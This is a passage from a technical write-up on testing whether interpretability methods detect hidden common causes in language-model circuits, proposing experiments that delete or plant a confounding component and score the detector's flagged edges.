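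None of these scores measures how well a method detects hidden confounders. The methods have access to every component in the computation graph, and the AUROC treats a false edge the same whatever caused it. CPR and CMD depend only on how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The other track of *MIB* tests whether swapping a feature's value between two prompts changes the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts, and it doesn't involve hidden variables either.

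Many evaluations would not detect a spurious link. Most studies keep all outgoing connections of the chosen components, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out, so a circuit can score well with the wrong edges. A test of a detector therefore has to score individual edges. Models with known circuits are useful for this, but the circuits in *InterpBench* consist of larger parts such as attention heads. *InterpBench* lists planting circuits at the level of subspaces, which would suit SAE features, as future work.

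### Deleting a known common cause

In other fields, researchers test methods by hiding variables they have recorded. Mameche and colleagues did this with a molecule in immune cells, and Blöbaum and colleagues with variables in benchmark datasets. Yoon hid 20 or 40 of 100 simulated neurons and gave the model up to 20 extra nodes to stand in for them. Adding nodes kept improving spike prediction, but the connectivity error fell at first and then levelled off or rose slightly. Better prediction therefore does not by itself show that a method has accounted for hidden neurons correctly. Yoon measured the overall error in connection strengths, not whether the model could identify spurious links.

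A language model would allow a more precise version of this test, because a researcher can record any component and check its effects by intervention. The test could work as follows:

1. Choose a component H that affects several later ones, and confirm these effects by intervening on H. List the pairs of affected components in which neither affects the other.
2. List true links that H does not confound. Include a link only if an intervention confirms it and the effect matches the observed slope.
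3. Learn the graph and run the detector with H in the table. Note which pairs on the two lists it flags.
4. Delete H and any near-copies of it from the table, but let the network run normally. (Ablating H would remove the very correlations that the detector is supposed to explain.)
5. Learn the graph and run the detector again. Count the new spurious links, how many of them the detector flags, and how many true links it wrongly flags.
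6. As a control, delete a component that affects only one recorded component. This hides no common cause, so any new flag is a false alarm.

If A affects B only through H, deleting H creates a direct link between them, which the researcher should not count as spurious.

The researcher should also check how well the remaining columns predict H. If they predict it almost perfectly, deleting H removes very little information, so a detector that flags nothing has not failed.

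Both counts in step 5 are needed to work out how often a flag is correct, which also depends on how common spurious links are. Suppose a detector flags 75% of spurious links and 20% of true ones. Then 79% of its flags are correct if half of all links are spurious, but only 29% are correct if a tenth are. The test should also cover many choices of H, including broad causes such as the language of the text and narrow ones such as a single topic, because methods differ in which causes they can detect.

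Deleted components may be easier to detect than real hidden causes, because an SAE or another method can record all of them, while the causes that matter most in practice may be the ones that SAEs miss. A researcher can avoid this limitation by planting a hidden cause. For each token, they draw a random number $z$, add it to two components that don't affect each other, and leave $z$ out of the table. If the two components are uncorrelated with variance 1 and $z$ has variance 0.25, their correlation becomes 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Varying the size of $z$ shows how strong a hidden cause has to be before the detector finds it.
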